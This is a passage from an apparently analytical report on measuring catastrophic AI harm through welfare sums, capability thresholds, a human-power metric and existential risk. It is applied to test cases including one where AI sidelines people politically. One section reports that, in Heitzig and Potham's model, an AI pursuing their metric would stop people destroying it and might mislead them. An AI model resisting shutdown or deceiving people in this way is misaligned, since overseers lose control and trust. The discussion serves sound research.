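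Adding up the answers requires two assumptions that are not obviously true. One person's 6 has to mean the same as another's, and a fall from 8 to 7 has to be as large a loss as a fall from 4 to 3.

It is also unclear which theory of welfare the WELLBY measures. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which tells British officials how to use such data to judge policies, describes wellbeing as "how people feel", which sounds like hedonism. But a person can feel miserable while training for a marathon and still be satisfied with life. The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that satisfaction with life as a whole amounts to having one's desires about that life fulfilled. If so, the WELLBY measures welfare as desire theorists define it, and a hedonist should use the question about happiness instead.

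### The test cases in WELLBYs

Slump is simple to score. Fifty million people lose 1 point for 5 years, which comes to 250 million WELLBYs.

Scoring Outbreak requires a value for being dead. Researchers call this the neutral point: the level of satisfaction at which another year of life is neither good nor bad for the person. Each lost year then costs the difference between the satisfaction the person would have had and the neutral point:

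WELLBYs lost = deaths × years lost per death × (life satisfaction − neutral point)

If the 20,000 people killed in Outbreak would each have lived another 40 years with a life satisfaction of 7, and the neutral point is 1, the loss is 20,000 × 40 × 6, or 4.8 million WELLBYs. This is 240 WELLBYs per death.

Estimates of the neutral point vary widely. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) lists eight, ranging from 0.56 to 6.05 with an average of 2.82. The wording of the question makes a large difference. In one British pilot survey, the answer was 1.26 when researchers asked at what level life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when they asked where the balance lies between satisfied and dissatisfied. For the lowest estimate, interviewers asked just 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point life becomes worse than dying.

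| Neutral point | WELLBYs lost in Outbreak | Slump's loss as a multiple of Outbreak's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (lowest estimate) | 5.15 million | 49 |
| 1 | 4.8 million | 52 |
| 2.82 (average) | 3.34 million | 75 |
| 5 (middle of the scale) | 1.6 million | 156 |
| 6.05 (highest estimate) | 0.76 million | 329 |

Theory doesn't settle where the neutral point lies either. As Dupret and Plant point out, a neutral point of 5 implies that saving someone whose satisfaction would stay at 4 makes things worse, while a neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony. They think 5 makes sense for a hedonist using a happiness scale, because it is midway between happy and unhappy. On a life satisfaction view, it may be up to each person to decide when life is worth continuing.

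The choice of neutral point can change Outbreak's score by a factor of nearly seven, but no value on the scale gives Outbreak a higher score than Slump. Even if the victims would all have lived at a perfect 10 and the neutral point were 0, the loss from their deaths would be only 8 million WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 1, Slump is as bad as about 1.04 million such deaths, just enough to put it in the top level of severity in the survey of 272 experts.

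Two refinements in Dupret and Plant's formula make little difference here. One discounts later years because the future is uncertain. At 1.5 per cent a year, this would cut Outbreak's score by about a quarter and barely affect Slump's. The other adds the grief of people who knew the dead, which the test case leaves out. For Outbreak to match Slump, each death would have to reduce the welfare of the living by more than 12,000 WELLBYs. Grief alone could not do that, but fear might. If fear of an epidemic lowered the satisfaction of 245 million people by 1 point for a year, Outbreak would be about as bad as Slump.

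Scoring Outage requires a price for a WELLBY. The Treasury's central value in 2021 was £13,000. The range in its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* runs from a value consistent with the government's existing value for a QALY to one taken from estimates of what people would pay for higher life satisfaction. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, updates the central value to £15,920 in 2024 prices. At that value and 1.3 dollars to the pound, 200 billion dollars is worth nearly 10 million WELLBYs, about twice the loss in Outbreak.

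This reverses the order that Outage and Outbreak had at the US Department of Transportation's rate, because a death, counted as 240 WELLBYs, is worth only about 5 million dollars at the British price. But the conversion is rough, and the result depends heavily on who bears the loss. HM Treasury notes that extra income does less for wellbeing as people get richer. If the 200 billion dollars fell evenly on 330 million Americans, at about 600 dollars each, and lowered each person's life satisfaction by a hundredth of a point for a year, the total loss would be 3.3 million WELLBYs, less than in Outbreak.

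Measured in WELLBYs, sidelining people causes no loss if they remain as satisfied as before. The Treasury's guidance lists the ability to influence decisions among the things that matter for wellbeing, so in practice their satisfaction might well fall. But WELLBYs would then count only how people felt about losing influence, not the loss of influence itself.

### Adding up the losses

All these totals are utilitarian sums. A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare and gives each unit the same weight, whoever has it. If w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second's, and so on, total welfare is:

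U = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The harm done by a disaster is the fall in U. Prioritarians think that a loss is worse when it falls on someone who is already badly off, so they adjust each person's welfare before adding:

P = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The function f rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. The square root is a simple example. A fall in welfare from 100 to 81 lowers the square root by 1, from 10 to 9. For someone who starts at 25, a fall of only 9, to 16, also lowers it by 1, from 5 to 4.

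Suppose everyone in the test cases would have lived 80 years at a satisfaction of 7, with a neutral point of 1. A full life is then worth 480 WELLBYs. Outbreak's victims die at 40 with 240 WELLBYs, while Slump's workers end up with 475. The square root of lifetime WELLBYs falls by about 6.4 for each person who dies and by about 0.11 for each worker. Multiplying these losses by the number of people affected makes Slump about 45 times as bad as Outbreak, compared with 52 times on the utilitarian sum. Priority for the worse off narrows the gap because people who die young have had less welfare over their lives.

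The gap can also widen. If Slump's workers had spent their whole lives at a satisfaction of 4, they would have had only 240 WELLBYs to begin with, and Slump would be about 63 times as bad as Outbreak. Prioritarians would care less about Outage if its losses fell on rich shareholders. Sidelining would still score zero, because it leaves welfare unchanged and there is no loss to weight.

Either sum depends on whose welfare it includes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, which would exclude the welfare that people abroad lose in an Outbreak there. Many philosophers would include future people and animals, and some would add AI systems if their lives can go well or badly for them.

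### Many small losses against a few large ones

Each worker in Slump loses 5 WELLBYs, while each person who dies in Outbreak loses 240. Slump has the larger total only because it affects 2,500 times as many people. The same arithmetic gives stranger results when each person's loss is tiny. Suppose AI-written spam lowered the life satisfaction of all 8 billion people by a thousandth of a point for a year. Nobody would notice it, but the total loss of 8 million WELLBYs would exceed the loss from 20,000 deaths.

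The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the classic example against this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man, Jones, is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving very painful shocks. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. He compares complaints one person at a time, so the viewers' disappointments don't add up to a larger complaint, and no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

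This objection is convincing against ranking the spam above Outbreak, but less convincing against Slump, because five years without work, unlike a missed football match, is a serious harm. Comparing harms strictly one person at a time would also rank a single death as worse than 50 million lost livelihoods, which few people would accept.

Some utilitarians accept the results of adding up welfare, even in cases like Jones's. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that people already trade lives for small conveniences. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most drivers oppose it because they want to arrive a little sooner. His example shows that people are more willing to weigh small benefits against lives than Jones's case suggests, though drivers also share the risk, whereas Jones suffers alone for the viewers' benefit.

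Another reply is to give larger losses more than proportional weight, for example by squaring each person's loss before adding. A worker's 5 WELLBYs become 25 and a death's 240 become 57,600, so Slump scores 1.25 billion and Outbreak 1.15 billion, which is nearly a tie. The spam's score falls to 8,000. But there is no particular reason to choose squaring, and the ranking depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, Slump is still more than seven times as bad as Outbreak, while with an exponent of 3, Outbreak is 44 times as bad as Slump.

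A simpler way to exclude the spam is to set a minimum loss per person. If a person's loss counted only when it reached 1 WELLBY, the spam would score zero and Slump would keep its full 250 million. If the minimum were 10, Slump would score zero too. With any minimum, a small change in one person's loss can decide whether it counts at all. The minimum would also have to apply to each person's total loss from AI. Otherwise, if twenty products each took half a WELLBY from the same person, they would seem to do no harm.

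The minimum could instead depend on the competing harm. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), argued that smaller claims count against a larger one only if they are serious enough by comparison. Missing part of a football match is irrelevant when someone else faces death, but losing a home or medical care may not be. Counting only the 10 million people in Slump who can no longer secure housing or medical care still gives a loss of 50 million WELLBYs, about ten times the loss in Outbreak. So even a fairly demanding minimum can rank Slump as worse than Outbreak.

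### What is known about AI's effects on welfare

The best evidence relevant to Slump comes from ordinary unemployment. According to the Treasury's 2021 guidance, unemployed people report life satisfaction about 0.5 points lower than people with jobs. Its estimate for Britain is 0.46 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.53. The researchers controlled for income, so this loss comes on top of the lost wages. They also found that satisfaction stays low for as long as unemployment lasts. Some of the studies followed workers after their plants closed, which helps to rule out the possibility that unhappy people were simply more likely to lose their jobs.

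Slump's fall of 1 point is therefore about twice the measured effect. The extra half point is an assumption, though it might come from lost income or from the loss of housing and medical care. With a fall of 0.46 points, the loss in Slump would be 115 million WELLBYs, still 24 times the loss in Outbreak. Workers who lost their jobs to AI along with millions of others might feel less ashamed than people do in ordinary unemployment, but they would also have less hope of finding another job.

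Researchers have tested the effects of chatbots on loneliness more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

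The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but because the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also compared only different kinds of chatbot use, so it could not show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

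In a University of British Columbia trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a person and about 2 per cent among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal. The chatbot did no measurable harm in itself, but it could still do harm if people used it instead of talking to each other.

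Results just after a conversation look better for chatbots. In a seven-day experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbot does not account for the whole improvement.

The longest of these studies followed more than 2,000 people for a year and surveyed them every three months. 404 Media reports that people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and that lonelier people later tended to use chatbots more. Both effects were small. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, warned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both patterns.

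Small effects on many people could still add up to a large loss. In the Treasury's guidance, moderate and mild loneliness differ by 0.7 points of life satisfaction. If chatbots moved 10 million people from mild to moderate loneliness for a year, the loss would be 7 million WELLBYs, more than the loss in Outbreak. None of these studies shows that this has happened.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and the company accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users the month the paper came out, so these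 percentages come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people respectively.

These are counts of people in distress who use ChatGPT, with no comparison group. About 5 per cent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal for reasons unrelated to it. ChatGPT may have made some distressed users worse and helped others. To turn the figures into WELLBYs, researchers would need to know how satisfied with their lives the same people would have been without the chatbot.

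## Measuring what people can no longer do or be

Sidelining causes zero harm when measured in WELLBYs, yet many people would call it a disaster. The capability approach gives a reason to agree with them. Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. Both judge how people are faring by their real opportunities rather than by what they own or how they feel.

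### Functionings and opportunities

Functionings are, in Sen's words, "the various things a person may value doing or being", such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A human capability is the opportunity to achieve a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses the standard example of fasting and starving. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

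Whether someone has an opportunity depends partly on conversion factors, the conditions that let people turn resources into functionings. A bicycle is very useful to a healthy adult in the Netherlands, which has good cycle paths. It is much less useful to someone who lives in a desert or has a bad knee, or to a woman whose neighbours disapprove of women cycling.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put Sen's idea into symbols:

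b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, c is their own characteristics, s is the state of their society, f is the way they choose to use what they have, and b is the resulting set of functionings. An older woman who wants to borrow library books needs the bus fare (x), eyesight and the ability to read (c), and a town with a library she is free to visit (s). If the town closes the library, she has as much money and skill as before but can no longer borrow books. London and Heidari write Q for all the combinations of functionings open to a person.

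Sen objected to measuring resources because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. In 1990 the doctors Colin McCord and Harold Freeman reported that Black men in Harlem were less likely to reach the age of 65 than men in Bangladesh, a far poorer place. In Slump, a government payment that replaced someone's whole wage might still leave them unable to get medical care, because about half of Americans get health insurance through an employer.

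Sen also objected to relying on reported satisfaction, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to expect little and be content with it.

### Nussbaum's ten minimums

Nussbaum lists ten central human capabilities:

- life: living to a normal age
- bodily health: being able to have good health, food and shelter
- bodily integrity: moving about freely and being safe from assault
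- senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with the education this requires
- emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel anger
- practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it
- affiliation: living with other people, as an equal
- other species: living in some relation to animals, plants and nature
- play: laughing and enjoying leisure
- control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms

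She chose these because they are, as Ratti and Graves quote her, "so central that their removal makes a life not worthy of human dignity". In her view, a government must secure a minimum of each for every citizen, and plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another.

London and Heidari use Q* for the set of ways of living that are open to a person and meet every minimum. They argue that an action is a serious moral wrong if it leaves someone's Q* empty. This test is stricter than checking the ten items one at a time. Someone who can afford rent or medicine, but not both, would pass separate checks for housing and treatment, even though no way of living open to her meets both minimums.

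### Two levels for disasters

The philosopher Colleen Murphy and the engineer Paolo Gardoni applied the capability approach to earthquakes, floods and other hazards. In *The Role of Society in Engineering Risk Analysis* (2006), they argued that risk analysts had no consistent way to count consequences such as psychological trauma. They proposed measuring a disaster by what people are still able to do afterwards.

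*The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks* (Murphy and Gardoni, 2007) sets two levels for each human capability, an acceptable level and a lower, tolerable one. Ideally, people should never fall below the acceptable level, and a risk is acceptable if the probability that they will is small enough. If that is impossible, a fall below the acceptable level is tolerable as long as it is temporary and reversible, and the probability of falling below the tolerable level is small. Nobody should ever fall below the tolerable level, even briefly.

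They use shelter to illustrate the difference between acceptable and tolerable levels. An adequate, permanent home is acceptable. Temporary housing is tolerable in the emergency just after a disaster, but not if it goes on too long. Homelessness is never tolerable. Gardoni and Murphy (2008) divide the time after a disaster into emergency response, short-term recovery and long-term recovery, which gives officials a rough way to decide when temporary housing has lasted too long.

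To apply the method, analysts first choose which human capabilities to measure. Each must be important enough to justify asking other people to protect it, and people must be able to affect it. It must also suit the purpose of the analysis and add information that the others don't. Murphy and Gardoni want the list to be as short as possible. For analyses of safety, they suggest living a long life, bodily integrity and bodily health.

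Nobody can observe an opportunity directly, so analysts then pick an indicator for each one, such as the share of people with a permanent home. Democratic processes set the two levels, much as courts work out what a constitutional right requires in practice.

The next step is to estimate how likely people are to fall below each level, taking account of how severe the hazard might be. Suppose a town has a 10 per cent chance of a small earthquake next year and a 1 per cent chance of a large one. A given resident has a 1 per cent chance of falling below the tolerable level if the small earthquake happens, and a 50 per cent chance if the large one does. The resident's total risk is (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.5), or 0.6 per cent.

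Murphy and Gardoni at first add the indicators into a single index and compare the total with each level. They then point out a flaw: excellent schools could hide the fact that people have no homes. Their alternative checks every human capability separately. If C₁ is a person's level of the first one, a₁ its acceptable level and m₁ its tolerable level, then:

P(acceptable) = P(C₁ ≥ a₁ and C₂ ≥ a₂ and … and Cₙ ≥ aₙ)

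P(intolerable) = P(C₁ < m₁ or C₂ < m₂ or … or Cₙ < mₙ)

In the remaining outcomes, every capability is above the tolerable level but at least one is below the acceptable level. These outcomes are tolerable only if the shortfall is temporary and reversible. Murphy and Gardoni also want analysts to repeat the calculation for separate groups, because the average can be good even when most people in one neighbourhood fall short.

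### Estimating what people could have done

Most studies that use the capability approach measure functionings, because what people did is much easier to observe than what they could have done. Murphy and Gardoni (2010), in *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis*, accept this practice for basic functionings, which almost everyone chooses when they can. If people are sleeping in the street after an earthquake, we can safely assume they have nowhere else to go.

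This shortcut can fail for other functionings. Suppose a commuter can take three routes to work and always takes the same one. If a flood closes one of the others, her journey looks the same in the data, but she has fewer options.

Murphy and Gardoni's solution is for analysts to group similar people, for example by age, gender and socio-economic status, and give each person a score for their whole combination of functionings. Scoring the combination matters because some opportunities exclude each other. Two parents with small children might each be able to take a demanding job, but not both at once.

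A group's average score measures how good its members' options are, and the standard deviation measures how widely those options range. Suppose two groups both average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the second with 0.2. The second group has more freedom if the scores cover things that people reasonably choose differently, such as careers, but more inequality if they cover food and shelter.

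This is a clever way to measure something that can't be observed directly, but a wide spread of careers can also come from luck or family connections. The method also assumes that what similar people have done indicates what a person could do, which may not be true once AI does much of the work.

Tabandeh, Gardoni and Murphy (2018), in *A Reliability‐Based Capability Approach*, treat the capability approach as a problem in reliability engineering, which calculates the chance that a bridge or power grid will fail from the chances that its parts will. They build statistical models that predict each functioning from things that are easy to measure or forecast after a disaster. They then combine the predictions to find the probability that a person's state is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. The method also shows which functionings contribute most to the result, so a government knows where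 to spend its money.

A report for the US Army had already tried this approach on Maiduguri, a Nigerian city of about 1.2 million people that the armed group Boko Haram has often attacked. Wang, Tabandeh and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Socioeconomic Impacts of Cascading Infrastructure Disruptions Using the Capability Approach*, used 16 indicators to measure ten human capabilities, including being sheltered and having access to energy. They treated the intolerable state as the failure of a series system, which, like a chain, fails as soon as any one part does. If the parts fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard formula is:

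P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The parts of a city depend on one another. Wang and colleagues note that a broken water pump can shut down a power plant that needs cooling. Analysts therefore have to model how one failure leads to another. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the system fails if any part does. If the parts fail independently, the system has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing. If they always fail together, the chance is only 1 per cent, but the failure is far worse.

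### A definition of catastrophe

Murphy and Gardoni use their two levels to judge risks and do not define catastrophe. The following definition is an adaptation of their work, with help from London and Heidari's Q*. It counts a person for as long as no way of living open to them keeps every central human capability at or above the tolerable level. The harm metric is the total time that people spend in this state:

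S = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

where t₁ is the number of years for the first person, t₂ for the second, and so on. A harm is catastrophic if it puts enough people below the tolerable level for enough person-years. Legislators would have to choose both numbers. With limits of 1,000 people and 100,000 person-years, for example, 2,500 deaths that each took away 40 years of life would just qualify. So would leaving a million people homeless for about five weeks.

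Outbreak qualifies easily, because 20,000 people each lose 40 years, or 800,000 person-years in total.

Slump puts 10 million people below the tolerable level, if that level includes housing and medical care. The case doesn't specify how long they lack these. If they lack them for the same 5 years that their life satisfaction is lower, the total is 50 million person-years, about 62 times Outbreak's. Slump's total is larger than Outbreak's if they lack them for more than 29 days.

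The other 40 million workers in Slump lose their jobs but keep their homes and medical care, so they don't count. Murphy and Gardoni might object that if decent work belongs to the acceptable level, five years without it is hardly temporary. A broader definition could then include these workers too.

As described, Outage scores zero because its only losses are in dollars. In a real outage of that size, some people would probably go without water, heating or medicine. If 10 million people had no safe water for a month, that would add about 830,000 person-years, slightly more than Outbreak's total.

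Sidelining has by far the highest score. Nussbaum's list includes taking part in politics, and people in this case permanently lose all influence over government. If that happened to all 8 billion people, the total would pass Outbreak's in less than an hour.

The AI-written spam that affects everyone slightly also scores zero under this definition, because nobody falls below a minimum. This follows from the basic idea that people are entitled to enough of certain things, whereas a welfare measure needs an extra rule to get the same result.

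### The approach in AI research

Researchers on AI have mostly used the capability approach to judge individual products. London and Heidari's 2023 model was an early attempt to make the approach precise. They distinguish trivial benefits, which merely add an option, from meaningful ones, which improve a person's central human capabilities or help her live the life she values most. For most people, a smart speaker that plays music without a phone offers only a trivial benefit. But a system that helps someone with early memory loss plan meals and shop within a budget could keep her living independently.

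They also argue that an AI system should not take away the ways of living a person values most unless it leaves her something at least as good by her own standards. This protects people who are well above every minimum. A concert pianist who lost the use of one finger might still be able to live a decent life, but not the one she wanted.

London and Heidari point out that relying on an AI system can create danger. Once someone needs it to manage her food or medicine, a fault can push her below a minimum that she could once meet without the system.

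Ratti and Graves designed audits of AI systems that build on this approach. They recommend asking which conversion factors the developers assumed users have. Their main example is an American health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It used past spending on care to predict medical need, but spending reflects need only for people who can get care. As a result, Black patients appeared healthier than equally sick white patients.

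Ratti and Graves also imagine a system that selects people with diabetes for deliveries of healthy meals. If the developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the programme will fail people in insecure housing. In the audit they propose, developers document how they built the system, software flags passages that involve conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists review the results. The audit is most useful for finding people whom a product leaves out, and it was not designed to estimate the severity of a disaster.

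### Human power as the ability to attain many goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further and propose that an AI system should increase human power. They draw on Sen's work, but without the list of capabilities. They define a person's power by how wide a range of possible goals she could attain, whatever her actual goals are.

A goal g is any set of conditions that a person might want the world to meet. C(g) is the probability that she attains it if she tries, with a discount for delay. Her individual power, in bits, is:

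I = log₂ [C(g₁)² + C(g₂)² + … + C(gₖ)²]

If she can attain any one of eight goals with certainty, and no others, her power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The formula squares the probabilities so that reliable goals count for more. Two certain goals give her 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50 per cent chance give her 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from axioms that require only that the exponent be greater than 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

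To combine the power of several people at one time, they use:

P = −log₂ [2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)]

The number ξ sets how much the formula favours people with little power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 3 bits each, P is 2. If one has 6 bits and the other none, P is about zero, although the total is still 6 bits. If ξ is 10 and 1,024 people start with 1 bit each, no gain to the other 1,023 could make up for one person falling to zero.

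A final formula combines P over time and over uncertain futures. In its simplest form, where E is the average over possible futures, it is:

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …]

P₀ is the combined power now, P₁ is the combined power one step later, and so on. A larger η gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the distant future. A large fall in L could serve as a definition of catastrophe, though Heitzig and Potham propose L only as a goal for AI systems.

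The metric can show a voter gaining power when elections are abolished, even though it seems ideal for Sidelining. Suppose parties A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of winning an election, and one voter among millions hardly changes the odds. Her probabilities of achieving the goals "party A governs" and "party B governs" are then both 0.5. Their squares add up to 0.5, which gives −1 bit. If an AI system abolished elections and installed party A for good, the probabilities would be 1 and 0, and her measured power would rise by 1 bit, to zero, because the result had become predictable.

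The problem is that C(g) includes goals that come about without the person's help. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring the power of groups as well as individuals, which would probably solve this. Before the takeover, voters acting together can put either party in office, so they have 1 bit of power, and after it they have none.

The paper analyses simplified situations and does not report tests with real people. In most versions of one example, an AI system that pursued L would let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would end its help for good. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

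### Who writes the list

The number of people who would fall below the tolerable level can change from zero to 8 billion depending on the list used. This table shows the number in each test case for three lists: the three items that Murphy and Gardoni suggest for safety, the ten that Wang and colleagues used in Maiduguri, and Nussbaum's ten.

| Test case | Safety | Maiduguri | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
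| Outbreak | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Outage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slump | Up to 10 million | 10 million to 50 million | 10 million |
| Sidelining | 0 | 0 | 8 billion |

Sidelining scores zero because the Maiduguri list has no item for political influence. The list does include earning an income, so all 50 million workers in Slump might count.

Sen declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He thought people should choose the items through public discussion, according to what they needed the list for. Nussbaum replied that a theory of justice must have some definite content, since otherwise a society could leave out whatever its rulers found inconvenient. Her reply is persuasive for a definition of catastrophe. Developers need to know in advance which harms count, and people who have just lost their political influence would struggle to get that loss added to the list.

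The minimums raise a similar difficulty. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's minimums lie. Murphy and Gardoni would let each society set minimums that are realistic under its current conditions. This makes sense for a poor country that cannot yet afford universities for everyone, but it could go wrong in a slow disaster. After ten years of mass unemployment, a government might decide that a bed in a shelter was now an acceptable home, and the victim count would fall without anyone's life improving. Fixing the minimums before the harm begins would prevent this.

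### How to weigh the items

The definition above counts a year without political influence as equal to a year without food. Few people would agree with that weighting, which is the main reason Sidelining scores so high. Nussbaum's refusal to allow trade-offs does not solve this problem, because comparing the severity of two disasters requires weighing different kinds of loss against each other.

Poverty researchers have faced the same problem. The United Nations Development Programme's Multidimensional Poverty Index gives each deprivation a weight and counts a person as poor if the weights of their deprivations add up to at least a third. Poor housing has a weight of one eighteenth, so someone who lacks only a decent home is not poor on this index. These weights would leave out many of the people who lost their homes in Slump. A definition of catastrophic harm from AI would need its own weights,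 and any choice would be controversial.

Analysts could instead report the numbers for each capability separately and leave readers to weigh them. That is more honest than giving a single total, but to set a legal threshold, someone must still decide how many people would have to go without a vote for the harm to be as bad as one person going without food.

### Paternalism

Nussbaum argues that governments should protect opportunities and let people decide whether to use them, so that a list of things everyone needs does not dictate how people live. A monk who fasts and never votes loses nothing by her standard if he could choose to eat and vote. London and Heidari likewise think society should not force people who find their jobs fulfilling to stop working long hours.

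The reply is less convincing when analysts infer opportunities from behaviour, as Murphy and Gardoni do for basic functionings. Their method would count someone who sleeps outdoors by choice as homeless. This error matters little in a disaster, when very few people choose to live on the street.

Interfering with people's choices is harder to justify than measuring their opportunities. In London and Heidari's example, a woman absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, and a friend pulls her off. The friend is justified because he knows where she wants to go, she has missed a fact that would change her mind, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is a minor intrusion. Heitzig and Potham's AI system would interfere in a much wider range of cases. Even without knowing what a person wanted, it would withhold the means of self-harm from her unless it expected her not to use them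 that way.

### How to count death

Measures of disadvantage can misleadingly improve when people die. The economists Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee pointed out in 2007 that when a poor person dies of poverty, the usual statistics show less poverty. An average of housing and health after a disaster could also improve if the worst-off had died and it covered only survivors. Murphy and Gardoni list being alive among the functionings, which avoids this problem as long as analysts include the dead.

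It is less clear how much a death should count. A headcount treats a death the same as one night of homelessness. Counting person-years accounts for duration, but it still treats a year of lost life as equal to a year of homelessness, even though a homeless person can see friends, read and vote.

One answer is to count every central human capability that a person loses. Someone who dies loses all ten on Nussbaum's list, so Outbreak's total rises from 800,000 to 8 million. Shelter and health care both come under bodily health, so Slump's total stays at 50 million if people fall below the minimum only on that capability. Slump is then about six times as bad as Outbreak, compared with 62 times before. Sidelining would take almost nine hours to pass Outbreak, instead of less than one.

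## Measuring lost control and a lost future

The harm from sidelining, measured in person-years, keeps growing for as long as there are people. Researchers who study existential catastrophe judge a disaster by how much of humanity's future it destroys, so they care most about losses like this, where most of the harm falls on people who have not been born yet.

### From a death toll to humanity's potential

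Some early definitions of global catastrophe were numerical. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). This equates one death with 1 million dollars of damage, a twentieth of the amount implied by SB 53's thresholds. Covid-19 passed the death threshold, since WHO estimated nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. But humanity recovered, and we can't tell from a death toll alone whether it would recover from another catastrophe.

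*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational, which covers almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing, and they threaten the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

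To explain why this category matters so much, Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Most people think the reverse. If Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, 10 million billion people would still be to come. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

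Humanity could also survive but lose its potential. It might never reach "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology possible. It might reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it with good prospects and then permanently ruin them. Bostrom's examples include a permanent plateau somewhat above today's level of development. He could count a world richer than ours as an existential catastrophe because he compares it with what humanity could have achieved.

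Critics have objected to both Bostrom's scope scale and his high bar for existential risk. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* points out that an earlier version of the scale mixes space with time. It has no place for a survivable mutation that passes down one family indefinitely without becoming global. Separate scales for space and time would fix this. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, raises a more serious objection, that the high bar puts disasters causing mass suffering across the planet in a lesser category. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would not count as existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The classification matters because Bostrom also argues that existential risks are more serious than any others of equal probability.

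In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither his definition nor Bostrom's makes it easy to tell when that potential has been destroyed.

### Greaves's candidates

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, looks for a more exact definition by trying several and finding cases that they handle badly.

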